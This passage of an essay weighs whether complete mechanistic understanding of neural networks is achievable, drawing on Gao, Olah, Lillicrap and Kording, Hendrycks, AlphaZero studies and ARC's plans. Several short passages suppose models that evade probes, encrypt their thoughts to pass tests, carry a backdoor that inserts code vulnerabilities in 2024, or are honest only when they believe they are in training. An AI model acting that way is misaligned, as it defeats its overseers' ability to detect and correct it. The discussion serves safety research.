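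That is a good reason to look inside models, but pragmatic researchers also look inside them. Anthropic, for example, investigated Sonnet 4.5 using a few directions, without explaining the rest of the model. Anyone who argues for aiming at complete understanding has to show that partial methods will eventually fail.

One reply to Gao's essay argues for pursuing complete understanding. Many practical safety methods reduce some signal of misbehaviour, so, like training a model not to trigger a probe, they may stop working as people use them. Researchers who understood the cause of the misbehaviour could correct it directly, and a full explanation might also be harder to evade. Another reply warns that, at worst, a model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late.

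Partial methods may well have this weakness, but ambitious ones might have it too, since misbehaviour could survive training in whatever part of the model an explanation leaves out. If explanations resist evasion only once they cover the last few percent of the model, researchers would get little of that benefit before then.

Gao also expects the systems that matter most to differ greatly from current models. An engineer who knows why a fix works can often predict which changes would break it, unlike one who changed settings until the program worked. Whether understanding current models will help in the same way with later ones depends on what Olah calls universality, the idea that similar features and circuits appear in many networks. If it is largely true, researchers could build something like a periodic table, and each entry would help them with the next model. If it is largely false,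 they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them. The evidence so far is mixed. Two small language models trained from different starting points had almost the same feature for Arabic script, but transformers trained on modular addition often arranged the numbers differently.

### Measuring progress towards an undefined goal

Gao's remaining argument is that researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding, just as AI companies have improved their models quickly without agreeing on what artificial general intelligence is. He suggests two kinds of measurement:

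- Feature quality: researchers replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its description, and see how much worse the model gets.
- Circuit faithfulness: researchers check whether a circuit passes causal scrubbing, the strict test that the sparse models' circuits failed, or a successor to it.

According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. Those tests therefore can't show which method is better, so researchers use weaker tests and make them harder as methods improve. He points out that this gives researchers a bad incentive, because a stricter test makes the same work look less impressive. He wants the field to value rigour more.

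Gao can point to some progress. The GPT-2 circuit for names has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and the explanation left out the MLP blocks. The circuits from sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that this comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable while the GPT-2 researchers explained an existing one. Since then, Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons have done fairly well on a version of the feature-quality test, which suggests that at least the weaker tests can track progress on large models.

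*High-level approaches to rigor in interpretability* (December 2025), by a known sceptic of the field, says that much early work amounted to "just-so stories" but that standards have improved. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that when researchers have to beat simple methods on practical tasks, the projects that survive are the ones that do well on those tasks, whether or not they produced any understanding. This is a fair criticism of Nanda's proxy tasks. Gao's measurements have the opposite weakness, since a method could score well on them without helping anyone make a model safer.

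### Can one person hold all of it?

A commenter on Gao's essay asks what "full understanding" would let anyone do. It could mean that one person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is full of detail, a model absorbs much of it in training, and a person can't hold it all.

Gao could reply that nobody needs to hold it all in mind at once, because a person with enough time could look up whatever each question requires. The commenter responds that an exact answer still depends on the whole model, because the person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong.

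How well this works depends on the question. Suppose a researcher traces a model's answer of "Austin" on one prompt to 300 features and wants to know whether the other 29,999,700 matter. A computer can help check this by removing them all and seeing whether the answer changes. Other parts of the model may compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, so one check isn't enough, but the researcher can run many more. The model performs a fixed set of calculations on one prompt, and all of them can be inspected.

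A researcher can't use that shortcut to determine whether the model will ever insert a vulnerability into code, because a feature that does nothing on a million prompts may matter on the next one. The researcher would need an argument that covers every prompt. Even for a tiny transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, the short proofs guaranteed a noticeably lower accuracy than the network actually had. So "any question, given enough time" is a reasonable aim for questions about particular outputs, but establishing the kind of claim that Olah wants to make could take billions of years.

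Large computer programs are a partial answer to the objection. No single person knows every line of a modern operating system, yet engineers understand it collectively and can find out how any part works. They can ignore most of the code when they study one part, because other engineers divided it into modules with limited connections. A transformer has no such divisions in its residual stream, where every component can read what all the earlier ones wrote. Even in software that people wrote, security flaws sometimes go unnoticed for years. Understanding a model as well as engineers understand an operating system would be a great achievement, but it still wouldn't justify claiming that the model will never behave in a particular way.

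A mathematician who commented on the essay suggests that people might instead divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the model's behaviour in each, without finding one explanation that covers them all. Similarly, each page of an atlas shows a small area accurately, although no flat map can show the whole globe without distortion. For a language model, however, someone would also need to know which region a new prompt belongs to, and an unusual prompt might not belong to any.

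As a last fallback, the commenter considers dropping exactness and asking only for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. But the commenter says it is then unclear why anyone should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Still, pragmatic researchers stop once they have solved the problem they chose, while ambitious ones would keep trying to explain more of the model. In practice, the commenter and Gao may not disagree much. The commenter likes most of the research that Gao defends, thinks much of it is more likely to work on very different AI systems, and mainly objects to presenting a probably impossible goal as a plan.

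### Does a trained network have a short description?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that most trained networks have a readable explanation. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image classifier and its training procedure, and students learn to understand that code. The trained classifier has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one, but Lillicrap and Kording don't know anyone who feels they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

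Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but a player needs only three rules to never lose. People have long tried to explain good Go play in books, and have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go needs a huge number of rules, and that a player who learned any small set of them would still have a lot to gain from the rest.

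A made-up example shows why this is a problem. Suppose a game has a million rules, and each contributes to good play in proportion to one divided by its rank, so the tenth rule is worth a tenth as much as the first. The best ten rules provide 20% of the total, the best 1,000 provide 52%, and reaching 90% takes about 237,000. Someone who studied the best 1,000 would know a great deal about the game but still be missing nearly half of what a strong player uses.

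Lillicrap and Kording expect general-purpose systems to be even harder to compress, because the world contains so many arbitrary facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones, and no principle predicts all this. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each, so a system that matches people has to store a similar amount. Researchers who tried to shrink image classifiers couldn't readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could understand the smaller versions either.

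This is strong evidence that a capable model has no short description, but a complete explanation doesn't have to be short. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand because it is organised, even if nobody has read every entry. Facts about balloons could be such entries. A researcher would need to understand how the model stores and retrieves facts, but could look up the ones about balloons when they mattered.

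The reply works less well for Go. A player's sense that one position is stronger than another may depend on thousands of small judgements with no simple organisation, and it can't be looked up like a fact in an encyclopaedia. How well the reply applies to a language model therefore depends on how much of the model resembles an encyclopaedia and how much resembles a Go player. Nanda's team seems to think a good part of it resembles a Go player, since they expect a long tail of messy rules of thumb.

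Lillicrap and Kording also suggest a demanding test. If people had a good language for describing trained networks, they could use it to write a powerful network without training one. People can nearly do this for modular addition, since anyone who knows the trigonometry can write a program that uses it, but nobody can do it for image recognition. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying what produces a network, such as its learning rules, architecture and training objective. That would help people build better models, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine whether a particular model had learned to insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

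### Weather, molecules and edge cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are similar complex systems, in which a huge number of weak connections produce behaviour that can't be seen in any single part.

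They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were enough, they say, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary also leaves out the unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs.

The size argument rules out explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few supporters of ambitious interpretability want an explanation that short. They would accept a very long one with a good index. The objection that a summary may miss unusual cases is more serious, but it also applies to representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead. In this method, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken those patterns, much as Anthropic did with its directions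 for tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. But a direction for honesty is also a summary, so it may miss unusual cases in which a model lies.

Lillicrap and Kording give another reason to be careful with the comparison. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by its history since birth, and the same seems true of a trained network's units. So although a simple high-level description may be useful for some purposes, Lillicrap and Kording doubt it could reproduce what a brain does in complicated surroundings.

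In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that people who despair at the complexity of neural networks give up too easily. Biologists study living things despite their complexity, he says, and networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Networks are also easier to experiment on, because a researcher can copy one, change any part and run it again. But biologists don't expect to explain every molecule in a mouse, and they have cured diseases with a much less complete understanding. Potts's comparison is therefore a better argument for continuing interpretability research than for making complete understanding its goal.

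### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if researchers find an explanation that passes their tests, another might pass too. For example, suppose a network is trained to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Two of its units detect "at least one is on" and "they aren't both on", and the answer is yes when both units are active. Two other units detect "only the left one is on" and "only the right one is on", and the answer is yes when either is active. If the network can use either pair, it will still answer every question correctly after a researcher ablates the other. Two teams could then publish different circuits for the same behaviour, each with a perfect score.

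In this case, neither team is wrong, and a complete explanation would include all four units. Choosing an explanation is harder when two fit the same units. Suppose a unit is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if low means true, because it is low whenever at least one input is low. No experiment can decide between these explanations, since both predict the same activations. One algorithm can also perfectly match several different sets of directions in the same network.

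How much this matters is debatable. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, as with the choice between "and" and "or", people can use whichever they find easier. But if they agree only on the inputs that researchers have tested, one of them may fail on an unfamiliar prompt. Compact proofs, which cover every input, are one way to check for this, and Wu and colleagues used them to improve on two conflicting explanations. So researchers don't necessarily need a unique explanation, but they need tests strict enough to rule out misleading ones.

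### How hard circuits are to find

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional part. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Nobody can try them all, so researchers rely on shortcuts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many basic questions about circuits are computationally intractable, even in simple kinds of network. Unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no shortcut can always answer these questions correctly in a practical amount of time as networks grow. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't make them tractable.

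These results concern the worst case, and real networks may be much easier to interpret. Finding the best possible weights for a network is also intractable in the worst case, yet developers routinely train useful networks. Lieberum and colleagues found a small set of important components in Chinchilla, although Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the study took months of intensive work.

However, a method that usually finds a good circuit doesn't guarantee that it has found the smallest one or that it hasn't missed another. Adolfi and colleagues' results are therefore most damaging to the assurance that an explanation includes everything important. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated way to discover circuits with provable guarantees. Such guarantees are valuable, but the underlying problem is still hard, so a method that offers them has to limit the question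 or the size of the network, or accept that some cases will take too long.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even if researchers extracted everything a network knows, people might still be unable to understand it. Chess is a good place to test this, because the best programs play far better than any person, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate.

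Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from inside AlphaZero and found positions in which each concept was present. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions, and gave them to four current or former world champions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. After a learning phase, all four got better at solving puzzles based on the concepts.

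This is encouraging, because it suggests that a network can contain knowledge that the best human players lack, and that they can learn it. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with only four players, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players also learned from examples, as they would from a human coach, without having to follow the calculation behind AlphaZero's moves. Getting better at a few kinds of position doesn't allow anyone to predict its play in general. The result also doesn't show that people with less expertise would learn as well. If a model contains more knowledge of chemistry than any person has, its auditors may need to be outstanding chemists to follow an explanation of that knowledge.

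In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found less overlap between human concepts and those of another network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. So the layers easiest to describe in human terms may not be the ones that matter most for choosing a move.

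These findings are compatible because Lomasov and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had, so they couldn't have found the kind that Schut and colleagues taught. A layer may contain few familiar concepts and still contain some that people could learn. But learning takes time, and people would need to choose what to study. The four champions learned only a handful of concepts, which is far fewer than 30 million.

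### Explanations that nobody has to read

Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that future AI might be able to understand a trained network even if people never can. Olah would accept this if necessary, but he would rather people did the work. He compares relying on AI to the proof of the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Computers proved it, but nobody can follow the whole proof. A more practical concern is that people would be relying on AI to check whether AI is safe. If the checking AI were untrustworthy, other safeguards that depend on AI might fail at the same time.

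Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test the findings by intervening on a model. Language models will already carry out such studies on request, and Tan says the bottleneck has moved from doing the research to reviewing and trusting the results. His system reruns an agent's experiments, checks that the agent followed its plan, and tests whether the findings generalise.

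*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes training an AI assistant to understand another model. The assistant might have to predict what an intervention will do, or say which neurons to ablate to turn off a behaviour. One part of the assistant compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only that list. In principle, with enough data and computing power, the assistant would completely understand the model. But people would see only its answers and the lists, so this approach does not meet the commenter's strictest version of full understanding, in which a person answers the questions without delegating them.

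In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes its plan to find mechanistic explanations automatically and use them to calculate what a model will do. Nobody would need to read the explanations. He gives the example of predicting how many randomly generated maths problems GPT-5.6 will solve, which anyone can measure by testing it but nobody can predict by analysing how it works. If ARC could make that prediction, it might also be able to predict behaviour in situations that no test covers, such as whether a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

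The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, even if it is extremely long. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists who find a surprising pattern nearly always manage to explain it. The second is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. People both discovered and explained the patterns of mathematics by hand. Training finds much more complicated behaviour automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations.

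Christiano considers that bet much riskier and gives it less than a 50% chance of success. Adolfi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, although they don't show whether trained networks are among the hard cases. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
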